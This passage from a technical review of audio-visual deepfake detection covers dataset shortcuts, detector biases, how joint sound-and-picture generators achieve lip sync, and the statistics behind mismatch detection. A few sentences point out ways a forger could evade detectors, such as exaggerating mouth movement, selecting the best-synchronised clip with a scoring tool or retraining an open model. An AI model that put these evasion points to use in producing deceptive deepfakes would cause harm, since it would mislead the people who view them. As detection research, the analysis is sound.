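Boldisor and colleagues gave AV-HuBERT random weights instead of trained ones, fed it only the sound, and trained the probe on top. The AUC was still 99.8% on FakeAVCeleb and 98.8% on AV-Deepfake1M. A random network preserves crude properties of the sound, such as how quiet it is, and the researchers suspect that the probe was detecting the opening silence. A probe trained on FakeAVCeleb had an AUC of 92.0% on AV-Deepfake1M, and one trained on AV-Deepfake1M had an AUC of 97.8% on FakeAVCeleb. Testing on a second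 dataset shows little when both datasets share the same accidental cue.

The picture alone was also enough for a high score. With CLIP, an image model that processes one frame at a time, without sound, the probe had an AUC of 99.8% on FakeAVCeleb and 96.5% on AV-Deepfake1M. Klemt and colleagues list two specialised picture-only detectors, LipForensics and RealForensics, at 99.8% and 99.96% on FakeAVCeleb, both above AVFF. DAV-Det, a newer detector that does not compare sound with picture, also scores almost perfectly on FakeAVCeleb.

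The trained networks did not rely only on shortcuts. AV-Deepfake1M labels the altered stretches, so Boldisor and colleagues could check whether the frames scored as most suspicious were the forged ones. For the untrained networks, they mostly were not. The trained sound networks reacted to the opening silence but also to the altered words, and one, Wav2Vec2, seemed to pick out the joins between genuine and synthetic speech. Those joins are real evidence of forgery, but a detector can find them from the sound alone.

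### Learning only from real video

A detector trained only on real video cannot learn that fakes begin with silence, so Smeu and colleagues built AVH-Align, which is trained that way. It uses AV-HuBERT's separate embeddings of the lips and the sound. A small four-layer network takes one embedding of each kind and outputs a number for how well they fit. As in AVAD's first stage, the network learns from genuine clips to match each moment of sound with its own video frame rather than a nearby one. AVAD then judges the pattern of delays, while AVH-Align uses the fit at each frame directly. It reverses the sign of the network's output, so that a poor fit gives a high number, and combines the numbers for all frames with the same log-of-exponentials formula as the linear probe.

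That last step, taking the log of the summed exponentials, matters for short forgeries. Suppose a ten-second clip has 250 frames, and every genuine frame scores 0 while five forged frames score 6. The forgery raises the clip's average from 0 to only 0.12, but it raises the log of the summed exponentials from 5.5 to 7.7. SpeechForensics averages over the whole clip, which probably explains part of the gap between its 68.2% on AV-Deepfake1M and AVH-Align's 83.5%. Boldisor and colleagues also compared AV-HuBERT's sound and lip embeddings directly, as SpeechForensics does. On AV-Deepfake1M, averaging gave an AUC of 68.1%, and using roughly the worst-matching moments gave 80.0%.

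Smeu and colleagues trained AVH-Align on 50,000 real clips from VoxCeleb2. On trimmed AV-Deepfake1M, it did as well as the supervised version trained on fakes from that set. It also transferred better between datasets. The supervised version had an AUC of only 63.6% on AV-Deepfake1M after training on FakeAVCeleb, and 70.8% on FakeAVCeleb after training on AV-Deepfake1M.

Boldisor and colleagues tested this approach using only fakes with both tracks altered. The alignment network, trained on real clips with AV-HuBERT's embeddings, reached an AUC of 96.3% on FakeAVCeleb and 87.3% on AV-Deepfake1M. With embeddings from the untrained AV-HuBERT, the AUC was 50.3% and 50.0%, so the silence no longer helped. Replacing the lip embeddings with CLIP's also brought the AUC close to 50%, because the method needs a representation of how the mouth moves. These results are the best evidence that sound and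 picture do disagree in the two older sets.

Detectors do worse on fakes from the internet. Boldisor and colleagues cut Deepfake-Eval-2024 into single-speaker segments, 70 real and 507 fake. Directly comparing sound and lips gave an AUC of 75.6% with a correction for constant delay and 62.7% without it, since many genuine internet videos are out of sync. The best linear probe trained on another dataset did about as well, at 76.0%, using only the lips. Its embeddings came from BRAVEn, a model trained on sound and picture together, so knowledge of how speech and lips go together can help even a detector that uses no audio. A probe trained on Deepfake-Eval-2024 itself reached only 75.5%, which suggests that the material is hard and not just unfamiliar.

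### Real people who are not speaking

Detectors can also learn a shortcut from how people behave on camera. Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026), in *When Stillness Looks Fake*, tested 16 publicly released detectors on recordings of genuine conversations, in which each person sometimes talks and sometimes listens. They cut the recordings into four-second windows, compared windows of the same person, and measured the chance that a detector gives a non-speaking window a higher suspicion score than a speaking one. A chance of 50% means no bias.

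All 16 detectors were biased against non-speaking people in RealTalk, a collection of YouTube conversations, and 14 were biased in each of the two other collections. The bias measure on RealTalk ranged from 52% to 86%. RealForensics and LipForensics, the two picture-only detectors that were almost perfect on FakeAVCeleb, had values of 86% and 67.5%. Even after Cascone and colleagues adjusted each detector's threshold to the collection, the median detector flagged 7.4% of non-speaking windows in RealTalk as fake, compared with 2.8% of speaking windows.

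The bias depends on how much the mouth moves. Cascone and colleagues re-animated the lips in fake videos and changed only the amount of movement. When they went from a still mouth to double the natural movement, the share of fakes caught fell from 93.5% to 50.3% for the detector DFD-FCG and from 72.3% to 29.0% for another, TALL. A forger could exaggerate mouth movement to avoid detection.

The bias probably comes from FaceForensics++, whose real videos all 16 detectors trained on. Lips in its fakes open and close at about 79% of the rate in its real clips, and only about ten of its 2,142 real training clips have as little mouth movement as a typical listener in RealTalk. When the researchers retrained DFD-FCG on one kind of fake at a time, the bias was 51.6%, close to none, with face swaps that barely changed mouth movement, and 78.3% with fakes from the program that reduced it most.

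For eight detectors, Cascone and colleagues built a second version of the final classifier with the bias largely removed. In seven of the eight, the AUC on FaceForensics++ differed from the original's by 0.12 points or less, so this usual benchmark could not have revealed the bias. They also tried correcting the scores for mouth movement, which lowered the median bias on new people from RealTalk from 65.7% to 49.3%. But the correction was too strong or too weak for many detectors on the other two collections, and it made fakes with little mouth movement harder to detect.

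None of the 16 detectors compares sound with picture, so the study is not direct evidence about mismatch detectors. Mismatch detectors have their own difficulty with footage of people listening, because there is almost nothing to compare.

### What the older scores say about mismatch

A tester can credit a score to the mismatch cue only after showing that the detector does better with both tracks than with either one alone. FakeAVCeleb can't show this, because Boldisor and colleagues' probe on AV-HuBERT already had an AUC of 100% with the sound alone and with the lips alone, as it did with both. On AV-Deepfake1M, the probe had an AUC of 100% with the sound alone and 99.9% with both. A supervised detector could therefore score nearly perfectly on these sets whether the mismatch cue is strong, weak or absent, and trimming the silence rules out only one of the other explanations.

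The real-only detectors support a firmer conclusion, but only for the forgeries they were tested on. In those, a lip-sync program, Wav2Lip or TalkLip, fitted the mouth to a finished voice track and left a mismatch that can be detected using AV-HuBERT's embeddings. AV-Deepfake1M, like FakeAVCeleb, contains no jointly generated clips. How much mismatch remains in such clips depends on how the generator links sound and picture during generation.

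## How generators produce sound and picture together

A lip-sync program draws a mouth to fit finished speech, while a joint generator starts with random noise for both sound and picture and has to make them fit each other as it removes the noise. Developers have trained both kinds of program using scores much like those that mismatch detectors compute.

### Training against a synchronisation judge

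Wav2Lip, which produced many of the fakes in the older test sets, redraws the mouth in real clips to match the sound. It got its accuracy from a second network that scores how well a short run of mouth images fits its sound, the "expert" in the title of the 2020 paper *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need*. The developers trained this scoring network on genuine video, then kept it fixed while they trained Wav2Lip to get higher scores from it. If the scoring network had kept learning, it could have started to rely on flaws in the drawn images instead of the match with the sound.

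Fakes from programs trained this way can score better than real speech, as Wav2Lip's did in Liang and colleagues' short-window test. A program trained for a high score probably learns to draw the most typical mouth shape for each sound, while real speakers mumble, turn their heads and leave some sounds half-formed.

### What the synchronisation measures record

Most papers on joint generation report three measures, and *SyncDPO* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses all three. Two of them, LSE-D and LSE-C, come from SyncNet. LSE-D is the distance between sound and picture at the best delay, so lower is better. LSE-C is SyncNet's confidence score, the gap between that distance and the median across delays, so higher is better.

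Suppose the best delay in one clip has a distance of 7.5 and the median distance across delays is 14. The clip's LSE-D is 7.5 and its LSE-C is 14 − 7.5 = 6.5. A second clip with a best distance of 9 and a median of 16 has a worse LSE-D (9) but a better LSE-C (7). Neither measure penalises a constant delay within the search range, because both use the best delay.

DeSync does penalise a constant delay, because it is the average size of the gap between sound and picture, in seconds, as estimated by another network, Synchformer. It also works for sounds other than speech, such as gunshots or drumming, so researchers use it for scenes where nobody talks.

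### From noise to a talking clip

Joint generators work on compressed versions of the sound and picture, called latents. *Unified Multi-Task Audio-Video Joint Generation* (Wang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in Apollo, a generator from Kuaishou, the company behind Kling. One encoder turns the soundtrack into 43 lists of numbers per second, each covering 1,024 readings of the sound wave. Another turns the video into three sets of numbers per second and reduces the image's height and width by a factor of 16. Each set therefore covers about a third of a second of video, long enough for a mouth to close and open again, and the decoder has to recover that movement from the numbers.

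During training, the developer mixes the compressed clip with random noise:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,z_1$$

Here $z_0$ is noise, $z_1$ is the real clip, and $t$ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The network receives the mixture and learns to predict $u=z_1-z_0$, the direction from the noise to the clip. If one number in the clip is 0.8 and its noise value is −0.4, the mixture at $t=0.25$ is −0.1 and the correct direction is 1.2. Moving in that direction for the remaining 0.75 gives −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, the original number.

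For joint generation, the developer mixes both tracks with noise at the same level $t$, and the network predicts a direction for each:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert u_v-\hat u_v(z^v_t,z^a_t,t)\rVert^2+\lVert u_a-\hat u_a(z^a_t,z^v_t,t)\rVert^2$$

The letters $v$ and $a$ stand for video and audio, and the hats mark the network's predictions. *Harmony* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula with the same two terms, except that its network predicts the noise instead of the direction. The network uses both noisy tracks to make each prediction, which links the sound to the picture.

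To make a new clip, the generator starts with noise in both tracks and moves them a little at a time in the predicted directions. Cheng and colleagues used 30 such steps. A jaw beginning to open in the half-finished picture can affect the half-finished sound at the same moment in the clip, and the sound can affect the jaw in the next step. Decoders then turn the finished latents into frames and a soundtrack.

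### Attention and a shared clock

Most current generators pass information between the tracks through attention, an operation in which each piece of one track takes a weighted average of pieces of the other:

$$\text{Attn}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the pieces that the operation updates, while the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the pieces that supply information. The length of the lists is $d$. The softmax turns the match between each query and each key into weights that add up to one. If a patch of the mouth matches three moments of sound with scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 79%, 11% and 11%, so the patch takes most of its information from the first moment.

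Harmony has separate streams for picture and sound that attend to each other. Each video step can attend only to a small window of sound around the same moment, which suits lip movement. Emotional tone and background noise depend on the whole scene, so a separate part of the network uses the entire video to adjust a sample of the speaker's voice, which the sound stream then draws on.

The two streams also need a common clock, because attention takes no account of order without position numbers and the streams have different numbers of steps. Harmony rescales the numbers:

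$$j'=j\cdot\frac{T_v}{T_a}$$

Sound step $j$ gets the position $j' = j \, T_v / T_a$ on the video's scale, where $T_v$ and $T_a$ are the numbers of video and sound steps. At Apollo's rates, a ten-second clip would have 30 video steps and 430 sound steps, so sound step 215, halfway through the clip, gets position 15. Without rescaling, the network has to match a sound to the nearest video step even if the sound falls between two, which makes the timing jitter. In Hu and colleagues' test on speech, rescaling raised the lip-sync score LSE-C from 4.29 to 4.80.

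### One stream instead of two

Apollo joins the picture, the sound and a text description of each into a single stream, where every piece can attend to every other piece in every layer. It numbers sound and picture in one time sequence, with the sound's numbers starting after the picture's last one.

Wang and colleagues tested this single-stream design against a two-stream version. The single stream had better lip sync (an LSE-C of 6.79, compared with 3.76) and a smaller estimated offset between sound and picture (a DeSync of 0.65 seconds, compared with 1.16). But the two-stream version's sound stream had started from random weights, and speech-recognition software got 67.5% of its words wrong, compared with 2.8% for the single stream. Much of the gap may therefore come from an undertrained sound stream. The researchers report that a second two-stream version, with a pretrained sound stream,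 learned faster but still did worse than the single stream.

Open models use both designs. *SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026) classifies LTX-2.3 as two-stream and daVinci-MagiHuman as single-stream. Two streams let a developer reuse an existing video model. Harmony, for example, reuses Wan2.2, which generates silent video.

### Why the tracks can still drift apart

Generating sound and picture together does not guarantee that they match closely. Hu and colleagues trained one network in two ways. Its lip-sync score rose much faster when it received clean sound and generated only the picture than when it generated both. They call the problem correspondence drift. Early in generation, both tracks are almost pure noise and keep changing, so neither has a stable target to match.

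Harmony brings back the older lip-sync task as a training aid. It trains on generating sound and picture together, on generating a picture for finished sound, and on generating sound for a finished picture. In the speech test, the extra tasks raised LSE-C, a lip-sync score where higher is better, from 4.80 to 5.09.

A further change, which applies only when the finished model generates a clip, had a larger effect. At each step, Harmony makes one prediction for the picture with the developing soundtrack and another with silence, then exaggerates the difference:

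$$\tilde\epsilon_v=\hat\epsilon_v^{\text{mute}}+s\left(\hat\epsilon_v^{\text{joint}}-\hat\epsilon_v^{\text{mute}}\right)$$

With silence, the network predicts a still face and a closed mouth, so the difference between the two predictions is mostly movement that goes with the sound. If the prediction for some number is 0.2 with silence and 0.5 with the real sound, and the strength $s$ is 3, the result is 0.2 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.1. Harmony does the same for the sound, using a motionless video in place of silence. LSE-C rose from 5.09 to 6.51, the largest gain from any part of the design. Exaggerating the difference could also make lips and sound match more closely than they do in ordinary speech, as training against a judge seems to have done for Wav2Lip, but Hu and colleagues did not test for that.

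The two tracks can also influence each other unequally. In *All modalities are equal, but video is more equal*, Rahamim, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared how the sound attends to the picture with how the picture attends to the sound. They found that the picture influenced the sound much more than the sound influenced the picture. In Wav2Lip the picture has to follow the sound, but in these joint generators the sound mostly follows the picture, so a badly timed mouth movement may go uncorrected.

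Rahamim and colleagues trained the weaker direction to copy the pattern of the stronger one. On 500 prompts, this lowered the DeSync of LTX-2, the predecessor of LTX-2.3, from 0.804 to 0.752 seconds. It lowered the DeSync of another generator, JavisDiT++, from 1.078 to 1.046 seconds, only slightly more than the stated margins of error.

### Rewarding synchrony directly

Ordinary training penalises a slightly early sound only a little, because most of the numbers in the clip are still right. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained Ovi, an open two-stream generator, on pairs of good and bad examples. The good example was a real clip, and the bad one was made by replacing one track with a track from another clip, or by stretching or squeezing it to between half and one and a half times its length. SyncNet is also trained on mismatched pairs, but to recognise mismatches rather than to avoid generating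 them.

The training compares the generator with a frozen copy of itself:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[(e_b-e_b^{\text{ref}})-(e_g-e_g^{\text{ref}})\right]\right)$$

Here $e_g$ and $e_b$ are the generator's prediction errors on the good and bad examples, "ref" marks the frozen copy's errors, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The loss falls when the generator, compared with the frozen copy, gets better at predicting the good example or worse at predicting the bad one. Training started with equal numbers of replaced and stretched tracks and gradually moved towards the stretched ones, which are harder to tell from good clips.

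Lip sync improved slightly, and the timing of other sounds improved more. On speech clips, LSE-D fell from 8.15 to 7.83 and LSE-C rose from 7.08 to 7.18. On clips of people hitting and scratching objects, DeSync fell from 0.47 to about 0.30 seconds. Simply training on more good clips made lip sync worse, lowering LSE-C to between 6.75 and 6.90. Using bad examples with a constant shift also lowered LSE-C, to 6.57, perhaps because generators rarely make that kind of error in speech.

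Cheng and colleagues checked lip sync with automatic measures, which agree only weakly with human judgment. Guan, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *SyncReward*, collected 80,000 ratings of clips from eight joint generators, including Veo 3, Kling 3.0, Seedance 2.0 and LTX-2.3. Raters gave each clip 0 for clearly out of sync, 1 for partly in sync or 2 for well synchronised. Using a separate set of 1,000 clips, they paired clips with clearly different ratings and tested how often each measure ranked the higher-rated clip above the other. For speech, Synchformer, the network behind DeSync, did so 60.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Their own model, SyncReward, trained on the human ratings, reached 85.1%.

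Any two raters gave the same score only 52% to 55% of the time, although they almost never gave opposite scores of 0 and 2. Many generated clips seem to fall in a middle range where viewers are unsure.

Guan and colleagues then used SyncReward to improve LTX-2.3 in two ways: generating 16 clips for each prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one, and training the generator itself to score higher. Human preference rose from 32.3% for the original model to 63.7% with the first method and 65.8% with the second, though these figures are provisional. When they used Synchformer as the reward instead, the 16-clip method reduced DeSync from 0.327 to 0.125 seconds, the best result of any reward, but human preference reached only 38.9%, which suggests that a generator can do very well on a synchronisation measure without looking much better synchronised to people.

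A forger could choose the best of 16 clips without access to the generator's internals, using a commercial service and any program that scores synchrony, including a mismatch detector.

Synchronisation measures also affect which clips a generator learns from. Wang and colleagues used Synchformer to remove badly timed clips from Apollo's training data, along with clips that failed other quality checks, and kept 27% of the material. Filtering of this kind leaves less of the loosely timed footage common on the internet in a generator's training data.

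### How the scores compare with real video

The scores below come from three papers. "Mixed scenes" includes clips without speech.

| Generator | Source of the score | Test material | LSE-C (higher is better) | LSE-D (lower is better) | DeSync, seconds (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVerse-1 | Hu and colleagues | Mixed scenes | 0.97 | 10.71 | 1.10 |
| UniVerse-1 | Wang and colleagues | Verse-Bench | 3.92 | – | 0.98 |
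| Ovi | Hu and colleagues | Mixed scenes | 4.04 | 9.62 | 1.14 |
| Ovi | Wang and colleagues | Verse-Bench | 4.28 | – | 0.82 |
| Ovi | Cheng and colleagues | Speech (LRS2) | 7.08 | 8.15 | – |
| Ovi with SyncDPO | Cheng and colleagues | Speech (LRS2) | 7.18 | 7.83 | – |
| Harmony | Hu and colleagues | Mixed scenes | 5.61 | 7.53 | 0.92 |
| Apollo | Wang and colleagues | Verse-Bench | 6.79 | – | 0.65 |

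Ovi's LSE-C ranges from 4.04 to 7.08 across tests, and that range is wider than the gap between Ovi and Apollo on the same test. A generator's score in one paper is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank in another.

The same problem makes it hard to say whether joint generators match or exceed real speech. Chung and Zisserman's two genuine examples had a SyncNet confidence of around 6 or 7, and the best scores in the table are in that range. But two clips of different people in different conditions are a weak reference point. Cheng and colleagues had genuine versions of their test clips, because LRS2 consists of real recordings, but they published scores only for the generated ones. There is direct evidence that sound and picture fit together better in Wav2Lip's fakes than in real speech, but these scores suggest only that the best clips from joint generators come close to real speech.

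### Generators in use in December 2026

The leading video generators now produce sound as a standard feature. ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), it builds on the joint audio-video design of Seedance 2.0 and generates up to 30 seconds of video with sound in one pass, twice the previous limit. Kling 4.0 followed in October with clips of the same length, stereo sound and lip-sync in several languages, according to gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (2026), which rates it as competitive with Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0. Kling AI says dialogue, sound and lip movement were designed to work together in the previous version, Kling 3.0.

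Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* presents a model that makes video from any mix of text, images, sound and video. Google released the first version, Gemini Omni Flash, in May 2026 but held back the ability to edit speech, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026). The video platform Artlist, which offers the model to its customers, lists native sound with synchronised lips among the model's features (*Gemini Omni*, 2026). Artlist says Omni is meant to replace Veo, but according to Digital Applied (2026), Google still listed Veo 3.1 as an active product when it launched Omni.

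OpenAI has shut down Sora. Some of the demand for it then moved to Chinese services, according to *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*, an article by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site. Sora 2 clips still matter for detection because test sets such as Peng and colleagues' include them.

Among the open models, LTX-2.3 has 22 billion parameters, and the version of daVinci-MagiHuman that Leotta and colleagues used has 15 billion. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or retrain such a model, as Guan and colleagues did with LTX-2.3, so a forger could train one to evade a particular detector.

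### Where sound and picture still come apart

Guan and colleagues describe failures that persist even in leading commercial generators. A voice may continue while the speaker's mouth stays still, or an impact may be heard before the objects touch. Unlike the drifting delay of a cloned voice over real footage, these errors can occur at one moment in a clip that is otherwise well synchronised. A detector that averages over the whole clip could easily miss them.

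Scenes with several people are harder because the generator also has to match each voice to the right mouth. Hu and colleagues show examples in which Harmony's attention is concentrated on the person speaking rather than on the others. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the generator picks the wrong person. Overlapping sounds are also difficult. Wang and colleagues found that Ovi and UniVerse-1 had trouble producing music and sound effects together, while Apollo did better in the examples they show. Cheng and colleagues leave clips with several sound sources, long videos and barely visible events as open problems for their method.

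Clip length matters for speech too. Cheng and colleagues used clips of up to five seconds, and SyncReward scores 4.75 seconds at a time, but Seedance 2.5 and Kling 4.0 can generate 30 seconds at once. Tests this short can't show whether sound and picture stay matched over several sentences, a consistency that Wav2Lip lacked.

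## The mathematics of detection by mismatch

In a jointly generated clip, sound and picture may match less well than in real speech, equally well, or better. A short calculation, starting from the best possible detector, shows what each case means for a mismatch detector.

### Three kinds of evidence

Let $a$ be a clip's sound and $v$ its picture. Let $p(a,v)$ be the probability of that combination among real clips and $q(a,v)$ its probability among fakes. A detector that knew both could rank clips by the likelihood ratio $p(a,v)/q(a,v)$, where a low ratio points to a fake. Iyengar, Varshney and Damarla note in *A Parametric Copula Based Framework for Multimodal Signal Processing* that, for any fixed false-alarm rate, no other detector misses fewer fakes than a test of this kind.

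A real soundtrack also has a probability $p(a)$ regardless of the picture, and a real picture has a probability $p(v)$ regardless of the sound. If the two were unrelated, their combination would have the probability $p(a)\,p(v)$. The strength of the real link is therefore

$$r_p(a,v)=\frac{p(a,v)}{p(a)\,p(v)}$$

An $r_p$ of 2 means that this sound and this picture occur together twice as often in real clips as they would by chance. Defining $r_q$ in the same way for fakes and taking logarithms gives

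$$\log\frac{p(a,v)}{q(a,v)}=\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}+\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}+\log\frac{r_p(a,v)}{r_q(a,v)}$$

An ideal sound-only detector would compute the audio term, and an ideal picture-only detector would compute the video term. The dependence term contains all the evidence that can be found only by comparing the two tracks.

Iyengar and colleagues derived a split like this for a microphone and a camera watching for trespassers. Ihler, Fisher and Willsky derived a more general one in *Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests for Statistical Dependency* (2004), and their analysis helps explain the appeal of mismatch detection. If a tester has to estimate the competing models from the data under test, the terms for differences between the models vanish and only the dependence terms remain. In one of their simulations, a test that assumed the wrong models rated the correct explanation as less likely than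 the wrong one. A detector that relies on one generator's traces runs a similar risk with an unseen generator. Checking for a link between sound and picture avoids that risk only as long as fakes lack the link.

### What a mismatch detector computes

Many mismatch detectors learn to pick the true companion of a sound or picture out of a group of wrong ones. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) showed that a score trained this way estimates a ratio equivalent to $r_p$. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, give the best possible score as

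$$s(a,v)=\log r_p(a,v)+C$$

where $C$ is a constant. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), training a classifier to separate matched from mismatched pairs leads to the same formula. AVAD's synchronisation network and AVH-Align use the first kind of training. SyncNet's distance-based training rewards the same distinction without giving exactly this formula. In practice the formula is an approximation in every case, because a comparison of two short lists of numbers cannot represent every detail of how speech and faces go together.

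Detectors of this kind train only on real clips, so their score doesn't include $r_q$. They compute roughly $\log r_p$, while the best detector would use $\log r_p-\log r_q$ together with the audio and video terms. How much the omission matters depends on the fake.

In an invented example, a speaker makes a closed-lip sound half of the time and an open sound the other half, and the lips are closed half of the time. In real clips, sound and lips agree 95% of the time. Each of the two agreeing combinations then has a probability of 0.475, compared with 0.25 if sound and lips were independent, so $r_p=1.9$ and $\log r_p=0.64$. Each disagreeing combination has a probability of 0.025, so $r_p=0.1$ and $\log r_p=-2.30$. If the fakes have the same mix of sounds and mouth shapes, the audio and video terms are zero, and only the dependence term can separate them from real clips.

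| Type of clip | Moments at which sound and lips agree | Average $\log r_p$ per moment |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 95% | 0.49 |
| Unrelated voice over real footage | 50% | −0.83 |
| Joint generator that reproduces the real link | 95% | 0.49 |
| Joint generator with a tighter link than real speech | 99% | 0.61 |

Laying an unrelated voice over footage makes the two tracks independent, so $r_q=1$ and the dependence term is exactly $\log r_p$. The mismatch detector therefore makes the best possible use of the link for these fakes, as expected, because the wrong pairs in its training are made in much the same way. Iyengar and colleagues proved that the gain from using the link equals the mutual information between the tracks, which is 0.49 in the first row. Over a long clip, each extra moment divides the share of dubbed fakes that pass as real by about $e^{0.49}\approx1.6$.

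When a generator reproduces the real link, $r_q=r_p$ and the dependence term is zero for every clip. Comparing the tracks then cannot improve even the best possible detector, and a detector that relies only on this comparison can do no better than guess.

When sound and picture are linked more tightly in generated clips than in real speech, the mismatch detector ranks the clips backwards. Each moment of disagreement lowers the coherence score by 2.30, which counts as evidence of forgery. But such moments are five times as common in real clips (5% against 1%), so a detector that used $r_q$ would instead add $\log 5=1.61$ to the evidence that the clip is real. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, measured a reversal of this kind on general scenes.

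AVH-Align has an AUC of 28.5% on TalkingHeadBench, which Wei attributes to less noticeable mismatches in that set. Less noticeable mismatches would explain a fall towards 50%, but not below it. Either the fakes' lips follow the sound unusually closely or the real clips in the set are loosely synchronised.

A generator can match sound to lips more closely than real speech does, even if it copies its training data perfectly. Gupta and colleagues prove that filtering training pairs by the quality of the sound and the picture separately leaves the best score unchanged, apart from a constant, provided that the selection of one doesn't depend on the other. Filtering by synchrony, as Apollo's developers did, breaks this condition because it judges the pair together. Suppose sound and lips agree at 99% of moments in four-fifths of ordinary footage and at 79% in the rest, which makes 95% overall.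 A developer who discards the less synchronized fifth trains the generator on footage with 99% agreement.

Early work on this type of detector, such as *Detecting Deepfakes Without Seeing Any* (2023), assumed that generators would only partly succeed at producing matching sound and picture, because this was so hard. The paper used the similarity between the two as a "truth score". In the formula, the assumption is that fakes have a lower $\log r_p$ on average than real clips.

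### Counting closed lips

The same three outcomes appear in a count like Agarwal and colleagues' check on M, B and P. In another invented example, a clip contains 20 sounds that need closed lips, and the detector flags it if the lips close for fewer than 16 of them. If the lips close with probability $c$ each time, independently of the other sounds, the chance of a flag is

$$P(\text{flag})=\sum_{k=0}^{15}\binom{20}{k}c^k(1-c)^{20-k}$$

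The calculation assumes that real speakers close their lips for 95% of the sounds that require it. This is lower than the 99.7% that Agarwal and colleagues measured, to allow for an automatic program sometimes misreading the mouth. The AUC in the table is calculated by ranking clips by their number of missed closures.

| Clip | Closure rate | Chance of a flag | AUC against real clips |
|---|---|---|---|
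| Real speech | 95% | 0.26% | – |
| Crude fake | 60% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Generator that equals real speech | 95% | 0.26% | 50% |
| Generator more exact than real speech | 99% | about 1 in 730,000 | 25% |

No threshold can separate the clips of the generator at 95% from real ones, because both have the same distribution of closures. Lowering the threshold from 16 closures to 15 would flag fewer real and generated clips, in equal proportion.

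The false-alarm rate of 0.26% holds only if the sounds are independent. In real footage, errors come in groups, because one blurred recording or one turned head affects many sounds. If poor image quality lowered the measured closure rate to 70% in one real clip out of 20, the detector would flag 76% of those clips, and the overall false-alarm rate would rise to about 4%.

A reversal is unlikely in this example. If real lips close 99.7% of the time, a generator has almost no room to do better on this test. It has more room on graded measures, such as how exactly the movement is timed or how typical the mouth shape is.

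### An upper limit on the AUC

The likelihood ratio identifies the best detector, and a related quantity, the total variation distance (TV) between real and fake clips, limits how good that detector can be. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of clips, between the probability that a real clip is in the set and the probability that a fake clip is. It is 0 if real and fake clips have identical distributions and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The clips that a detector flags are one such set, so the share of fakes it catches can exceed the share of real clips it flags by at most TV.

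The curve that defines the AUC therefore has to stay below a line that starts at TV, rises until it reaches 1, and then stays flat:

$$\text{AUC}\le\int_0^{1-\text{TV}}(x+\text{TV})\,dx+\text{TV}=\frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

This bound comes from *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). A TV of 0.2 limits the AUC to 68%, and an AUC of 90% requires a TV of at least 0.55. Catching 90% of fakes while flagging only 1% of real clips, as in the earlier example with one fake in a thousand, requires a TV of at least 0.89.

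The bound holds for any two groups, but Sadasivan and colleagues' argument that detection will get harder also assumes that better generators come closer to the human distribution. They support this assumption with estimates for text, in which the distance between web text and the output of GPT-2, an early language model, shrank with each increase in size across four versions of the model. Video generators may show the same trend, but the GPT-2 estimates are not evidence that they do.

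The distance that goes into the formula depends on what the detector receives. A detector that receives only closure counts is limited by the TV distance between the counts, which is zero for the generator at 95%. The TV distance between whole clips also reflects skin texture and vocal timbre, so it is never smaller than the distance between the counts and may be close to 1. Equal closure rates therefore defeat the closure-count test but don't affect methods that use other features of the clip.

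### More speech from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the bound is too pessimistic when a tester has several samples from one source, such as many posts from one account. With $n$ independent samples, the distance becomes

$$\text{TV}_n=1-e^{-nI+o(n)}$$

where $I$, the Chernoff information, is positive whenever the two distributions differ at all, and $o(n)$ is a correction that becomes negligible relative to $n$. The distance approaches 1 as $n$ grows, and the limit on the AUC rises with it. The number of samples needed grows roughly as $1/\text{TV}^2$, so halving the distance for a single sample quadruples the number. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUC on text rose from 73% to 97% when it received two independent passages from the same source instead of one.

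Longer clips also make lip closures a better test, provided the tester already knows that the fakes are too exact. With 20 sounds that require closed lips, flagging only clips with perfect closures would catch 82% of fakes that close the lips 99% of the time, but it would also flag 36% of real clips. With 200 sounds, flagging clips with at least 196 closures would catch 95% of these fakes and only 2.6% of real clips. A tester who still treated missed closures as suspicious would do worse with longer clips, because the fakes would more consistently miss fewer closures than real clips do.

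The failure rates that Agarwal and colleagues measured imply about one closed-lip sound every 1.6 seconds. At that rate, a 30-second clip contains about 19 of them, and collecting 200 would take more than five minutes of video. A forger can keep the fake short, but a video joined together from several generated clips would give a tester more of these sounds to check.

Differences between speakers are a harder obstacle. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples and find that more are needed. But if one real speaker in ten closes the lips 99% of the time, the rule for 200 sounds flags nearly all of them, and the false-alarm rate rises from 2.6% to about 12%. Longer recordings cannot bring it much below 10% without also letting the fakes through, because these speakers close their lips as often as the generator does. For the generator that closes the lips 95% of the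 time, the closure count gives no information, however long the recording is.

### Joint generation and a matched distribution

Generating sound and picture jointly does not guarantee that $r_q=r_p$. If a generator always closed the lips three frames after the sound, its two tracks would be tightly linked, but not in the way they are in real speech, so its clips would have a low $\log r_p$. A detector that corrects for a constant delay would miss this error.

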